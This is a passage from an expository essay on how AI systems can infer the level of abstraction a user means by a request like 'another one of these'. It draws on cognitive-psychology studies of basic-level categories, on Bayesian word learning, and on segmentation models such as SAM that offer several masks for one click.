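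How quickly people confirm a name also depends on the test. Tanaka and Taylor note that people confirm a subordinate name quickly when the wrong answers come from a quite different category, and slowly when they are lookalikes, such as a setter for a retriever. They also cite Murphy and Wisniewski (1989), who found that people could be as fast with superordinate names as with basic-level ones when the object appeared in a suitable scene.

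Defenders of the default can stop relying on recognition speed. Someone who recognises that something is an animal before recognising that it is a dog does not therefore want any animal, and the naming results don't depend on reaction times. Similarly, a model's confidence in "vehicle" will always be at least as high as its confidence in "car", but that is no evidence that the user would be happy with a bus.

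### The wheel and the car

None of these adjustments helps the system choose between the wheel and the car, which Rosch's levels don't rank against each other. Tversky and Hemenway's research on parts explains why this choice is so hard.

Tversky and Hemenway went back to the Rosch study's attribute lists for manufactured objects and fruit and separated parts, such as "legs" and "seat", from other attributes, such as "comfortable". Parts made up only 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level, but 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. When people think of a car, they are largely thinking of its engine, doors and wheels. Tversky and Hemenway also collected new lists for plants and animals, and there people mentioned parts early as well as often. For basic-level names such as "bird" and "tree", 71% of the parts came in the first half of a person's list, compared with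 about half for "animal" and "plant".

Tversky and Hemenway argue that parts make the basic level special because they link how a thing looks to what it does. A seat, for example, has a recognisable shape and is also the place to sit. Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, doubted that parts were essential and tested this with made-up categories of rectangles that differed in size, colour, edges and surface pattern but had almost nothing that could count as a part. A basic level still appeared, and further experiments showed that features other than parts could strengthen it or remove its advantage. Murphy concluded that parts are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a basic level. The dispute is about why people prefer "car" to "vehicle", so neither side's answer gives a system a reason to prefer "car" to "wheel".

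Another of Tversky and Hemenway's studies helps narrow the choice. They had 15 students rate the parts of various objects on a scale from 1, a very good part, to 7, not a good part. For cars, engines scored 1.5, wheels 1.9, radios 3.7 and hubcaps 4.4. The people who had originally listed the parts also stayed at what Tversky and Hemenway call "the level of seat and engine and wheel" and did not list parts of parts. A system could therefore treat the wheel as a serious candidate and give less weight to the hubcap or the valve, even though the finger points at them too. That leaves the car and the wheel as possible readings, and the wheel's good rating strengthens the case for it.

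A tap on the wheel may just be a way of pointing at the car, so it is weaker evidence for the wheel than it seems. Tversky and Hemenway point out that people mostly deal with whole objects through their parts. For example, they sit on the seat of a chair and lean against its back.

Research on how children learn words offers one reason to choose the car. When an adult points at something unfamiliar and says a new word, children tend to take the word as a name for the whole object, not a part, its colour or its material. Psychologists call this the whole-object assumption. A defender could adopt it as a second default and have the system choose the whole in part-whole hierarchies unless something singles out the part.

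But the assumption weakens when the child already has a name for the whole object. Markman and Wachtel (1988) taught three-year-olds new words for parts of objects. The children usually took the word to mean the whole when the object was unfamiliar, but were more likely to take it to mean the part when they could already name the whole. A user who taps a car is like the children who knew the name, because the user could have written "car" and didn't. This comparison is weak evidence either way, since "one of these" is not a new word and the user is not a child learning one. It is also unclear which object is the whole, because a wheel is a complete object with its own name and people can buy one separately. The whole-object assumption therefore supports looking for the car, but much less firmly than the naming experiments support "car" over "vehicle".

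### Songs, files and tasks

Rosch and her colleagues warned that their claims were about concrete objects. The movements of sitting down on a chair are part of its function, they explain, but handling a cheque involves movements that have nothing to do with what it is for. They thought this separation between movements and function was even more obvious for abstract categories such as causality and democracy.

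Many things people request from software resemble the cheque. A listener starts a song, an album or a playlist with the same tap, and all three may appear on screen as a small square picture with a title. Rosch and her colleagues located the basic level by four signs: many shared attributes, similar movements, similar shapes, and an average shape that people can still recognise. Only the first applies easily to a song or a file.

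Clustered features may be enough on their own, however. Murphy's rectangles had no use and nearly the same overall shape, yet a basic level still emerged. Murphy also notes that psychologists have found basic levels for personality types, computer programs and events. For events, he cites experiments by Rifkin (1985) and by Morris and Murphy (1990). So the idea also applies to things people can't touch. If users of a music service mostly say "jazz" when they could say "music" or "bebop", then "jazz" is a sensible default there for the same reasons that "car" is elsewhere.

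Even if events had a basic level, it wouldn't resolve the requests that cause trouble, because these usually leave unclear whether the user means one step or the whole task. Tversky and Hemenway give the example of eating at a restaurant, which consists of being seated, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Suppose that last Friday an assistant booked a table for a user, invited three friends and ordered a taxi, and the user now writes "do that again this week". Knowing that people prefer "dinner out" to "leisure activity" doesn't tell the assistant whether to repeat only the booking or all three steps. "Fix this test" raises the same part-whole problem.

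### An adjusted default

For kinds of concrete thing, the rule can be repaired if the system defaults to the level that similar users normally name for similar objects in the same setting. Adjusting for the object takes only naming data. Adjusting for the setting takes one decision by a designer. An app for birdwatchers can start from the species, and a furniture shop can start from the kind of chair. This adjustment probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because people with a special interest tend to gather in specialised places. Adjusting for the individual user takes a history of what that person has asked for and accepted, kept separately for each kind of thing, since the collie owner is an expert only on collies.

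Moving down a level can also be hard because there is often more than one way to do it. Tversky and Hemenway observe that a thing seems to belong to only one basic-level category but can belong to several narrower ones. The same pair of trousers can be straight-legged, denim and striped. The expert experiments largely avoided this problem because birds come in species and dogs in breeds. Cars do not divide so neatly, so a system that knows its user is a car enthusiast has good reason to be more specific than "car" but still has to choose whether to classify by model, body style or decade.

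Some everyday categories have hardly any narrower kinds that people can name. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, and kept the answers that at least a tenth of them gave. "Dog" and "pasta" each had 31 such kinds, but "sunflower" had only one. They then gave the same task to eight language models. Even for the best, Llama 3.1 70B, 18% of the phrases it produced did not occur anywhere in a large collection of Italian web text. One was a "red California fir", which does not exist. Today's models are much stronger and presumably invent less, but a system that narrows a request still needs to check that the narrower category is real.

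Even a well-adjusted default will be wrong more often than the original naming results suggest. If people mean the level they name, a system that always chose the species for Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers would be wrong 26% of the time, and one that always chose "dog" for the dog experts would be wrong 40% of the time. The corresponding figure for Rosch's students was 1.4%. Expertise explains only part of the gap, because Tanaka and Taylor's participants used narrow names for one picture in five even outside their own field. They were about 50 years old on average, and the pictures showed well-known birds and breeds, so the narrow names may have come to mind easily.

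## Inferring the level from wording, surroundings and examples

An AI system can treat the basic level as a starting bias rather than a default, and let the rest of the evidence strengthen or overturn it. Speakers tend to fit their words to the situation and sometimes give examples, so a request can carry a lot of information about the level they mean.

### Speakers with a listener

In Rosch's naming task the other pictures in the packet had no effect on the names, but nobody was going to act on what the students wrote. Graf, Degen and colleagues (2016), in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?*, gave the speakers a listener. They put 56 people into 28 pairs to play an online game. Both players saw the same three pictures, but only the speaker saw a green box around the target. The speaker typed messages into a chat window until the listener chose a picture. There were 36 targets, four from each of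 nine domains such as dogs, and each pair saw every target once, in one of four contexts. For a dalmatian, the other two pictures could be:

- another dog and another animal
- two other animals
- another animal and an unrelated object
- two unrelated objects

Speakers mostly used the narrow word in the first context, the only one where "dog" was not enough to single out the dalmatian. In the other three, they mostly used the basic-level word. They seldom said "animal", even when nothing else on the screen was an animal.

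Speakers used narrow words for a dog somewhat more often when it appeared beside other animals than beside unrelated objects, although "dog" would have been enough in both cases. They also used short narrow names such as "pug" more readily than long ones such as "chihuahua". Word choice also varied with the kind of object. For example, people mostly called gummy bears "gummy bears" whatever was next to them.

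Having a listener may not be the only reason the players' choices differed from those of Rosch's students. The students wrote down each name while going through a packet, whereas the players could see all the alternatives. Graf and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the successful trials because the speaker had used only a description with no category noun, such as "the thing facing left", and real requests will include many such descriptions.

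Kobrock, Uhlemann and Gotzner (2024), in *Superordinate referring expressions in abstraction*, studied a task closer to a request, in which speakers described a class instead of a single object. Their 58 pairs saw six pictures, two of them targets, and the speaker had to complete the sentence "Select all images with ...". The targets might be two dalmatians with another dog among the remaining pictures, a pug and a dalmatian with another animal, or a pug and a parrot with only unrelated things. The researchers left out rounds in which the listener chose wrongly or the speaker used no suitable noun. In the rest, they estimated that speakers used the narrow word about 90% of the time when the targets were two dalmatians, the basic-level word 97% of the time when they were two kinds of dog, and the superordinate word 99% of the time when they were two kinds of animal. So people do use the word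 "animal" when they mean more than one kind of animal, although they avoid it for a single dog.

### A model of the speaker

Graf and colleagues explain these choices with a model in which the speaker weighs how well a word would guide the listener against the effort of using it. The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes each word literally and considers every object it fits equally likely to be the target. Suppose the target is a dalmatian, next to a greyhound and a squirrel. "Dalmatian" fits only one object, so the literal listener is certain to pick the right one. "Dog" fits two, so the chance of picking the right one is 1/2, and "animal" fits all three, so the chance is 1/3.

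The speaker then chooses a word with this probability:

P(word | object) ∝ exp[λ × ln P(literal listener picks object | word) − cost(word)]

The weight λ sets how much the speaker cares about being understood, and the cost term is higher for long and rare words. When λ is 1 and the cost term is zero, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker uses each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of understanding it correctly. The three chances add up to 11/6, and dividing each by 11/6 gives the speaker's probabilities.

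| Word | Literal listener's chance of picking the dalmatian | Speaker's probability of using the word |
|---|---|---|
| "dalmatian" | 1 | 6/11 (55%) |
| "dog" | 1/2 | 3/11 (27%) |
| "animal" | 1/3 | 2/11 (18%) |

A speaker who cares more about being understood is more consistent. With λ at 3, the probability of "dalmatian" rises to 86%.

If an elephant replaces the greyhound, "Dalmatian" and "dog" both identify the target perfectly, so each gets 3/7 and "animal" gets 1/7. The model then favors "dog" because it is shorter and more common. On this account, the preference for the basic level follows from the words people have and doesn't need to be built in. With weights fitted to the data, the model's predictions correlated with speakers' choices at 0.79 for individual targets and 0.96 for the averages in each context.

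Word length and frequency probably don't fully explain the preference for basic-level words. The model predicted more superordinate words than people used, and word frequency had no clear overall effect on whether speakers chose the narrow term. Rosch's students had also preferred basic-level names when the superordinate was the more common word. Graf and colleagues leave open why basic-level words are short and common. A system doesn't need the answer, because its designer can add the preference by hand as part of the starting bias.

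The literal listener above treats a word as either true or false of an object, but some objects are better examples of a word than others. Graf and colleagues therefore had people rate how typical each object was, and used the ratings in place of true and false. The panda scored 0.75 as a "bear" and 0.98 as a "panda bear". *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to adjectives as well as nouns. A listener who hears "bird" is less likely to settle on a penguin than on a robin, so "penguin" is worth saying even when there is only one bird in sight. Similarly, in experiments the paper cites, speakers never said "the yellow banana" when there was only one banana, but they almost always said "the blue banana" if it was blue.

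### From the word back to the meaning

A system that receives a request is in the listener's position, so it has to run the model backwards:

P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object) × P(object)

If a dog of no recognisable breed replaces the greyhound in the earlier example with the dalmatian and the squirrel, the speaker can call that dog only "dog" or "animal". A literal listener would pick it with probability 1/2 on hearing "dog" and 1/3 on hearing "animal", so the speaker says "dog" with probability 3/5. For the dalmatian, the probability of "dog" is still 3/11. If both dogs were equally likely targets beforehand, a listener who hears "dog" should be 11/16, or 69%, sure that the speaker means the one without a breed. A literal listener would consider the two dogs equally likely, but a listener who considers what else the speaker could have said favours the dog without a breed, because someone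 who meant the dalmatian would probably have said "dalmatian".

The same reasoning works for levels. In the game that Kobrock and her co-authors designed, speakers who meant dogs in general said "dog" 97% of the time, while those who meant dalmatians said it at most 10% of the time. Speakers were therefore about ten times as likely to say "dog" when they meant dogs in general. A system that started with no preference for either reading could be about 91% sure of the broader one.

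Narrow words are harder to interpret, because the speaker may need one just to identify something. If a photo shows a dalmatian and a greyhound, a user who writes "more like the dalmatian" may only be specifying which dog, and might be happy with another breed, such as a pointer. If the dalmatian is the only dog in the photo, "the dog" would have been enough, so a user who names the breed probably cares about it. "Penguin" is weaker evidence, because people use that word whether or not the species matters to them. Degen and colleagues also note that speakers often add an unnecessary colour, as in "the small blue pin" when there is only one small pin, but much more rarely add an unnecessary size. A system that treats every adjective as a requirement will therefore sometimes exclude things the user would have accepted, most likely because of a colour word.

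All of this depends on what the user could see. The players in these games knew that their partner was looking at the same pictures. Somebody who types "car" into an empty search box isn't choosing the word to distinguish one car from another, and is in much the same position as Rosch's students. The alternatives that matter are those on the user's screen, and the system can easily misjudge the level if it uses the contents of its own database instead.

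### Broad words and "another"

A word that is broader than usual is informative too. Choe and Papafragou (2025) argue in *Distributional signatures of superordinate nouns* that "animal" is a poor way to pick out one dog, so people mostly use such words when the broad class is what matters or when they are talking about several things at once. People may also use a broad word because they don't know the usual name, like the parent who said "Some sort of animal". If a user taps a car and writes "find me another vehicle" rather than the more obvious "another car", the system has good reason to include vans and buses.

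Choe and Papafragou also searched about 1.3 million utterances addressed to young children for the words that surround seven superordinate nouns, such as "animal", and seven basic-level nouns of similar frequency, such as "cat". After "kind of" or "type of", the superordinate noun was nearly five times as likely as its basic-level partner. Superordinate nouns were also more likely in the plural and with "some", "all", "what", "which", "another" and "other", while basic-level nouns were more likely in phrases like "this is a ...".

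They then tested whether adults can use these clues. They analysed the answers of 120 people who saw sentences with every word blacked out except a made-up noun and, for most of them, one clue. The participants had to decide whether the noun meant, for example, "animal" or "cat". When they saw the singular noun alone, they had no clear preference. When it followed "another", "other", "kind of", "type of", "what", "which", "some" or "all", they chose the broader meaning about 79% of the time. Plurals had a weaker effect.

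The request "find me another one of these" contains "another". In the researchers' statistical model, seeing "another" or "other" made the odds of the superordinate nearly five times as high as seeing the noun alone. That increase may not justify returning any vehicle, because the study deliberately paired nouns of similar frequency, which removes most of the basic level's usual advantage. If a system starts out 20 to 1 in favour of "car" over "vehicle", a fivefold shift still leaves it at 4 to 1 for "car". The clue may also be weaker in this request because "another" comes before "one" instead of a noun.

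The available options can matter more than the wording. Choe and Papafragou describe an experiment by Golinkoff and colleagues (1995) in which people saw a banana, heard "Can you find another one?", and had to choose between a grape, a monkey and a crescent moon. Adults always chose the grape. There was no second banana, so they moved up to the next class that included one of the options, fruit. Three- and four-year-olds did this less than a quarter of the time.

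### How examples narrow a class

Users often show a system what they want instead of naming it. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied how people generalise from examples when learning words, using a task very close to a request for "another one of these". In the first experiment, 22 students helped Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke a different language, pick out the objects he wanted. The students saw one or three objects with a made-up name such as "fep" and clicked on all the other feps among 24 photos. When the example was a dalmatian, those photos included two more dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. The remaining photos showed vegetables and vehicles, which had their own trials with examples such as a green pepper and a yellow truck.

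The table gives the share of matching photos that students chose, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, with the animal examples as illustrations.

| Examples shown | Same narrow kind (dalmatians) | Rest of the basic-level category (other dogs) | Rest of the superordinate category (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |
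| A dalmatian, a toucan and a pig | 94% | 91% | 87% |

After one example, students mostly generalised to the basic level, which is consistent with treating that level as the default. Three examples overrode that preference, towards either a narrower or a broader level. When the examples were three different kinds of dog, students chose 91% of the other dogs and 4% of the other animals.

The second row is surprising because three dalmatians are just as consistent with "dog" and "animal" as one dalmatian is, so the extra examples rule nothing out. Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that three dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant any dog.

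To make this exact, assume that somebody picks the examples at random from the class they have in mind. If the class has K members, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/K. For n independent picks the chances multiply, which gives what Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle:

P(examples | class) = (1 / size of class)ⁿ

This holds if every example belongs to the class; otherwise the probability is zero. Smaller classes therefore have an advantage over larger ones, and that advantage grows with each example.

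Suppose there are 10 dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, and the starting bias favours "dog" over each of the other two by 20 to 1. Multiplying each level's starting weight by its likelihood under the size principle gives a score, and dividing each score by the total gives that level's probability.

| Class | Starting weight | Score after one dalmatian | Probability | Score after three dalmatians | Probability |
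|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians (10) | 1 | 0.1 | 33% | 0.001 | 98% |
| Dogs (100) | 20 | 0.2 | 66% | 0.00002 | 2% |
| Animals (1,000) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.000000001 | almost 0% |

After one example, the starting bias still makes the broader class slightly more likely. Two examples are enough to reverse this, raising the probability of the narrow class, dalmatians, to 83%, and a third raises it further.

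To predict whether someone will accept an object, the model adds the probabilities of all the classes that contain it. A labrador belongs to the classes of dogs and animals, so its total is 67% after one dalmatian and 2% after three. The students' figures for such objects were 76% and 16%. With these invented sizes, the model reproduces the pattern but exaggerates how far people narrow their interpretation.

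Xu and Tenenbaum's model measured the size of a class by how dissimilar people judged its members to be, because nobody has a count of all dogs in mind. It gave more starting weight to classes that stand out more clearly from their neighbours. The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89. Multiplying the starting weight of the basic-level classes by ten raised the correlation to 0.99, but the researchers had chosen that factor to fit the same data.

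The extra weight did not improve the fit for three- and four-year-olds. In the better-controlled of two experiments, they chose only 40% of the other basic-level objects after one example. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults learn the bias from long experience of how people use words. If so, the bias suits ordinary conversation, and a system has good reason to relearn it where people talk differently.

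Xu and Tenenbaum also tried simpler rules, including two that a designer might be tempted to use. The first chooses the narrowest class that covers the examples. It works for three examples but is much too narrow for one, because it would take a single dalmatian to mean only dalmatians. The second ranks objects by their average similarity to the examples. It works fairly well for one example, but three examples hardly narrow the results, because a labrador is about as similar, on average, to three dalmatians as to one. A "more like this" search that ranks photos by average similarity would have the same weakness.

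### Which examples count

The size principle assumes that the examples were picked independently from the class the user has in mind. When they were not, extra examples can provide much less evidence than they seem to.

Repeating the same example adds little. In one of the experiments with children, an adult either named a single object three times or named three similar objects once each. The children heard the new word three times in both cases, but they chose 40% of the other basic-level objects in the first and only 6% in the second. By the same logic, a user who taps one car three times has given only one example.

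It also matters who chose the examples. In another study that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an experimenter pointed at one object and called it a "fep", then either named two more like it or asked the learner to find two more. Learners who had to find them cautiously picked similar objects, and the experimenter confirmed that these were feps. Both groups therefore had essentially the same three examples, but only the learners who had received all three from the experimenter interpreted the word narrowly. The others generalised to the basic level, because their own cautious choices were no evidence of what the word meant.

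Software often creates this situation. If a site shows a user only hatchbacks and the user likes three of them, the three share a body style because of the site's selection. A system that narrowed its results in response would show even more hatchbacks, get more likes for them, and treat those likes as further evidence of a preference the user may not have. Examples that users bring themselves, such as photos they took in the street, are much better evidence.

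Rejections are simpler to handle because any class that contains the rejected item gets a probability of zero, provided the user refused it for being the wrong kind of thing and not for its price or condition. If a user gives one dalmatian as an example and says "no, not a labrador", the system can rule out "dog" in general. A phrase such as "it's a kind of dog" likewise rules out every class that includes anything other than dogs.

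The principle also helps when classes overlap without one containing the other, as classes of cars usually do. If a user's three examples are convertibles from three different makers, the examples don't share a maker, but it would be quite a coincidence for all three to be convertibles if the user wanted any car. Xu and Tenenbaum sketch how the principle would apply to words for objects and materials, such as "chair" and "wood".

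### The dispute over timing

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, offered a different explanation for the narrowing. People who see three dalmatians side by side can easily compare them and notice shared details, which could narrow their choices without any reasoning about coincidences. When all the examples were on the screen together, adults showed the usual narrowing, choosing 48% of the other basic-level objects after one example and 11% after three. But when the three examples appeared one at a time, for a second each, the result reversed, with 31% after one and 53% after three. A further experiment showed six examples one at a time, for which the size principle predicts very narrow choices. People still chose 52% of the basic-level objects, which was not reliably different from the 40% they chose after one example.

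Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the experiments also differed in order. Xu and Tenenbaum's students had seen the single examples first, whereas everybody in the experiments with examples shown one at a time had started with the sets of three or six. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying the timing, the order and two smaller details. They reproduced both earlier results and found that the order mattered most. When the single examples came first, people narrowed strongly after three examples, whether they saw them together or one at a time. When the sets of three came first, people narrowed as much after one example as after three, or slightly more. Lewis and Frank's explanation is that people who have just seen three green peppers treat the single green pepper that follows as a fourth.

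In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) avoided order effects by giving different conditions to different people, 511 in all. They too found narrowing with both sequential and simultaneous presentation.

The reply only partly answers the objection. Order can explain why people chose narrowly after a single example that came late, but not why people in the original experiments chose so broadly after three or six examples, because those came first. Lewis and Frank did not test sets of six. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed their data using only the trials that each person did first, and found that number and timing had independent effects. More examples made choices much narrower, and showing them one at a time made choices somewhat broader. Caplan also built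 a model that reproduces both effects by storing the most noticeable features of the examples, without comparing class sizes.

A system doesn't have to copy how people think, so the argument about mechanism matters less to it than the behaviour that both sides accept. If people generally take three dalmatians to mean dalmatians, a user who offers three can expect a system to do the same. But the experiments give reasons to be less confident than the formula implies, since people narrow less than it predicts and six examples may add little to three. One remedy is to allow for the possibility that the examples were not picked from the class the user has in mind. In that case the examples are no evidence of the size of the class, and only the starting bias is left, which gives another dog a 95% chance of being acceptable. If the system thinks there is a 15% chance of this, its overall figure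 for other dogs after three dalmatians rises from 2% to 16%, the same as the students'.

The finding about order suggests that people carry examples over from one question to the next. In Lewis and Frank's experiments, this happened even when the made-up name changed. A user who has just asked about three cars of one model and then taps a fourth is probably still thinking about that model, and a system that treats each request separately would miss that.

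### The tapped wheel

Both methods apply to "find me another one of these", though the wording helps less than usual. A user who wants a wheel and a user who wants a car may both think the tap made their meaning obvious, so neither has much reason to type the noun. The word "another" gives the system some reason to choose a broader class, but it doesn't show whether the user means the part or the whole.

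The tap is more useful, because the system can treat the spot as a sample. A user who wants a wheel has to tap a wheel, but a user who wants the car can tap anywhere on it. Suppose the wheels take up a tenth of the car in the photo, people who mean the car tap it at random, and the system starts out favouring the car 4 to 1. After a tap on a wheel, the car scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the wheel scores 1 × 1 = 1. The wheel is then the more likely reading, at 71%, despite the starting bias.

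However, people don't tap at random, and wheels stand out. If 30% of the people who mean the car tap a wheel, the car's score is 1.2 and the car becomes the more likely meaning, at 55%. The answer therefore depends heavily on that share. Designers can measure it, rather than guess, by recording where people tap when they go on to accept a car.

More evidence makes the result less sensitive to that number. If the user taps a wheel in a second photo of a different car, the probability that they mean the wheel rises to 96% on the first assumption and 74% on the second. An earlier message about a cracked rim could raise the probability more than a second tap. If such a message is 50 times as likely to come from someone who wants a wheel as from someone who doesn't, the message and the first tap together raise the probability to at least 97% on either assumption, provided the two clues are independent.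 Whether a given probability is high enough to act on depends on how bad a wrong search would be.

The system still has to decide how broad a class the user means. With a single photo, the size principle still favours the basic level unless the narrower class is much smaller or the starting bias is weak, so the system would look for any wheel or any car. More photos can settle both whether the user means the wheel or the car and how broad the class is. If the user taps the wheels of three cars of different makes and all three wheels have the same five-spoke design, the user almost certainly wants wheels of that design. If the wheels differ but the cars are all the same model, the taps still favour the wheel, but the shared model favours the car. The system then has to weigh the two, which it can do only if it considered that car model as a possible reading from the start.

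## Offering several readings at once

The best single guess about the tapped wheel depended on an uncertain number, the share of people meaning the car who tap a wheel. Even if designers measure that share correctly, a system that picks one reading will disappoint many users. Showing a few wheels and a few cars makes the number unnecessary because both readings are on the screen.

The main attraction of offering several readings is that small errors in judging how plausible each one is do little harm, though the system still has to work out which readings are plausible. The user can choose by looking at the options, without describing anything or needing another exchange first. This also suits users who have not yet decided what they want, such as the admirer of the parked car.

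### One click, three masks

Image segmentation is the task of marking exactly which pixels belong to an object, and the set of marked pixels is called a mask. People use it, for example, to cut an object out of a photo by clicking on it. The click comes with no words, which makes the part-whole problem especially clear. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) presents SAM, a model that handles such clicks. The paper's example is a click on a shirt, which could mean the shirt or the person wearing it.

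A model that can produce only one mask handles ambiguous clicks badly. Suppose a click on a wheel is paired with a mask of the wheel in half of its training examples and a mask of the whole car in the other half. The wheel's pixels are always in the correct mask, while the rest of the car's are in it half the time. The model can keep its average error low by marking the wheel with full confidence and the rest of the car with 50% confidence. This blend wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted either the wheel or the car. Mintun and colleagues describe this as averaging over the valid masks.

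SAM avoids blending different readings into one mask by predicting three masks for a single click. Mintun and colleagues chose three because nested objects are usually no more than three deep: a whole, a part and a subpart. For a click on a car's wheel, the masks might cover the car, the wheel and the hubcap. Training compares all three masks with the correct one but updates the model using only the closest. If the correct mask is the wheel, training improves the output that was already closest to it and does not penalise the output that predicted the car. Over many examples, the outputs can specialise in different levels instead of all converging on the same blend.

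The model also ranks its masks by estimating each one's intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the mask and the true object share, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect mask scores 1, but a mask at the wrong level can score far lower. If the tapped wheel takes up a twentieth of the car's area, a flawless mask of the wheel scores only 0.05 when the user meant the car. SAM's estimate depends only on the picture and the click, so an earlier message about a cracked rim would not move the wheel up the ranking.

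Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with a version that had only one output. Annotators rated masks from 1 (nonsense) to 10 (pixel-perfect), and the single-output version got consistently lower ratings. The researchers also used both versions to find as many objects as possible in a large set of pictures. Average recall, which measures how many of the labelled objects a model finds, was 59.3% for SAM and 54.9% for the single-output version. The ratings are more surprising, because by default the researchers evaluated only SAM's top-ranked mask. Learning to separate the readings seems to improve even the top-ranked one, so it can be worthwhile in a system that shows the user only that reading.

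Extra masks take up very little of the user's time. Once SAM has processed the picture, it takes about 50 milliseconds to respond to a click in a web browser. If the user adds a second click, SAM returns a single mask, because two clicks rarely leave much doubt about what the user means. For example, a user who clicks on a wheel and then on a door can't mean only the wheel.

### Five levels in a brain scan

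Three masks are not always enough. Mazurowski, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis*, tested SAM on 19 collections of medical scans. They describe a user who clicks on the dead tissue inside a brain tumour. The user could mean any of these:

- the dead tissue
- the whole tumour
- one hemisphere of the brain
- the whole brain
- the whole head

Three masks must leave out at least two of these readings. Mazurowski and colleagues still consider the multiple outputs very useful, because the user can select the one closest to the intended object.

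The choice of which three masks to offer also matters. On medical scans, SAM's top-ranked mask was usually a connected patch of similar brightness, and the others often extended beyond it. Those boundaries may not be the ones a radiologist cares about. Counting only the best of the three masks raised the average IoU for a single click only from 0.46 to 0.51, so there must have been many cases where none of the three was close.

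A single box around the target did better, scoring 0.59 with only the top-ranked mask. One likely reason is that a box shows the target's size as well as its location. If a user draws a box around the whole car, that mostly settles whether they mean the wheel or the car.

### Two readings of a phrase

SAM 3, a later model in the same series, accepts words as well as clicks (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", it marks every matching object in a picture or video. Phrases can be ambiguous too. A "mouse" can be an animal or a device, and a "mirror" can be the glass alone or the whole object, including its frame.

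When Carion and colleagues trained the model without treating ambiguity specially, it tended to output several valid but conflicting readings of a phrase. Their explanation is much like the one for SAM's blended masks. If half the training data treats the frame as part of the mirror and half doesn't, the model minimises its error by giving both answers with 50% confidence. The user then sees overlapping masks, some with the frame and some without. This technically offers several readings, but they are hard to use because nothing separates them.

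To fix this, the researchers trained two "experts" in parallel and, as with SAM's masks, adjusted only the one that came closest to the correct answer. Two experts worked best, and more than three were hard to train. Another component predicts which expert is more likely to be right, and the model uses only that expert's answer. This reduced the number of overlapping objects by 15%.

For phrases, SAM 3 computes two readings but commits to one. This keeps the picture clean but hides the other reading. A designer could keep both by putting them in separate, labelled layers and letting the user switch between them. For example, one layer could show mirrors with their frames and another could show them without, so the readings would no longer overlap on screen.

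SAM 3 also lets users correct its output by drawing boxes around examples. A box around one dog makes it find all the dogs in the picture, whereas a click on the dog marks only that dog, so users can choose between an individual and its class. But they can't use examples to switch between a whole and its parts. Someone who has typed "fish" has to change the phrase to get only tails, because drawing a box around a tail won't narrow the results.

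Video is harder because new readings can appear after the click. Carion and colleagues describe a click on a bicycle tyre when only the tyre is visible. Later frames show the rest of the bicycle, and the user may have meant all of it. SAM 2, the previous model in the series, predicts several masks at each step. If the user gives no further clicks, it continues with the mask that has the highest estimated IoU in the current frame, so having several candidates helps only while somebody is there to choose between them.

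### Letting the user set the level

Another approach is to let the user set the level directly. *UnSAMv2* (Yu, Darrell and Wang, 2025) modifies SAM 2 to take a click together with a number from 0.1 to 1.0. Low numbers give small parts and high numbers give whole objects, so a user could click once and then move a slider until the mask covers what they meant.

To train the model, Yu and colleagues needed masks that already had such numbers. They used an automatic method to find objects in 6,000 unlabelled pictures and divide each object into smaller and smaller parts. They then gave each mask a number based on its area:

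g = 0.1 + 0.9 × (√A − √A_min) / (√A_max − √A_min)

Here A is the area of the mask, while A_min and A_max are the areas of the smallest and largest masks in the same part-whole hierarchy. Suppose the hubcap in one photo covers 400 pixels, the wheel 2,500 and the car 40,000. Their square roots are 20, 50 and 200. The hubcap gets a scale of 0.1, the car gets 1.0, and the wheel gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 30/180, or 0.25. In a photo taken from further away, all three areas shrink by the same factor and the scales don't change, so the scale measures a mask's place in the hierarchy regardless of the object's size in the picture.

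After one click, the slider's average IoU across five test sets was 73.1%, compared with 58.0% for SAM 2. But reaching the higher figure requires somebody to pick the best of ten slider positions for every object. With only three positions, which is a fairer comparison with SAM 2's three masks, the average was 66.7%.

The position also has to be fairly accurate. On one test set of object parts, SAM 2 needed an average of 5.09 clicks to reach an IoU of 80%. The new model needed 4.21 at the best position, but 4.92 when the position was off by 0.1, so a small error removed most of the benefit. In all these tests the position came from a calculation, and a person who has to find it by eye may do worse. But people can see the mask change as they move a slider, and can stop when it looks right.

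Yu and colleagues also tried setting the number from a description. The user clicks and types a phrase such as "the cat's left eye", and a model that handles both text and images predicts the number. The average IoU on object parts was about 47%, compared with about 41% for the best existing system they tested. Much of the information was in the words, since one such model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the best numbers when it saw both the picture and the description, and 0.75 when it saw only the description. A phrase like "one of these" gives the model much less information. The two methods still combine well, because a system can set the slider from whatever clues it has and let the user move it.

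Similar controls exist for three-dimensional scenes. *PinPoint3D* (2025) mentions several such systems, including GARField, in which one adjustable number sets how finely the system groups a scene's contents. In *Online Segment 3D Gaussians via Launching Virtual Drones* (2026), the user clicks or draws a box to select something in a flat image, and the three-dimensional result keeps the level of that selection.

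All these controls work on part-whole hierarchies, which can be ordered by size. A picture gives no similar order for "this model of car", "car" and "vehicle", because the same pixels fit all three. A user can select the whole car with a slider, but the system still has to decide whether "another one" means another of the same model, any other car or any other vehicle.

### Lists of readings in text

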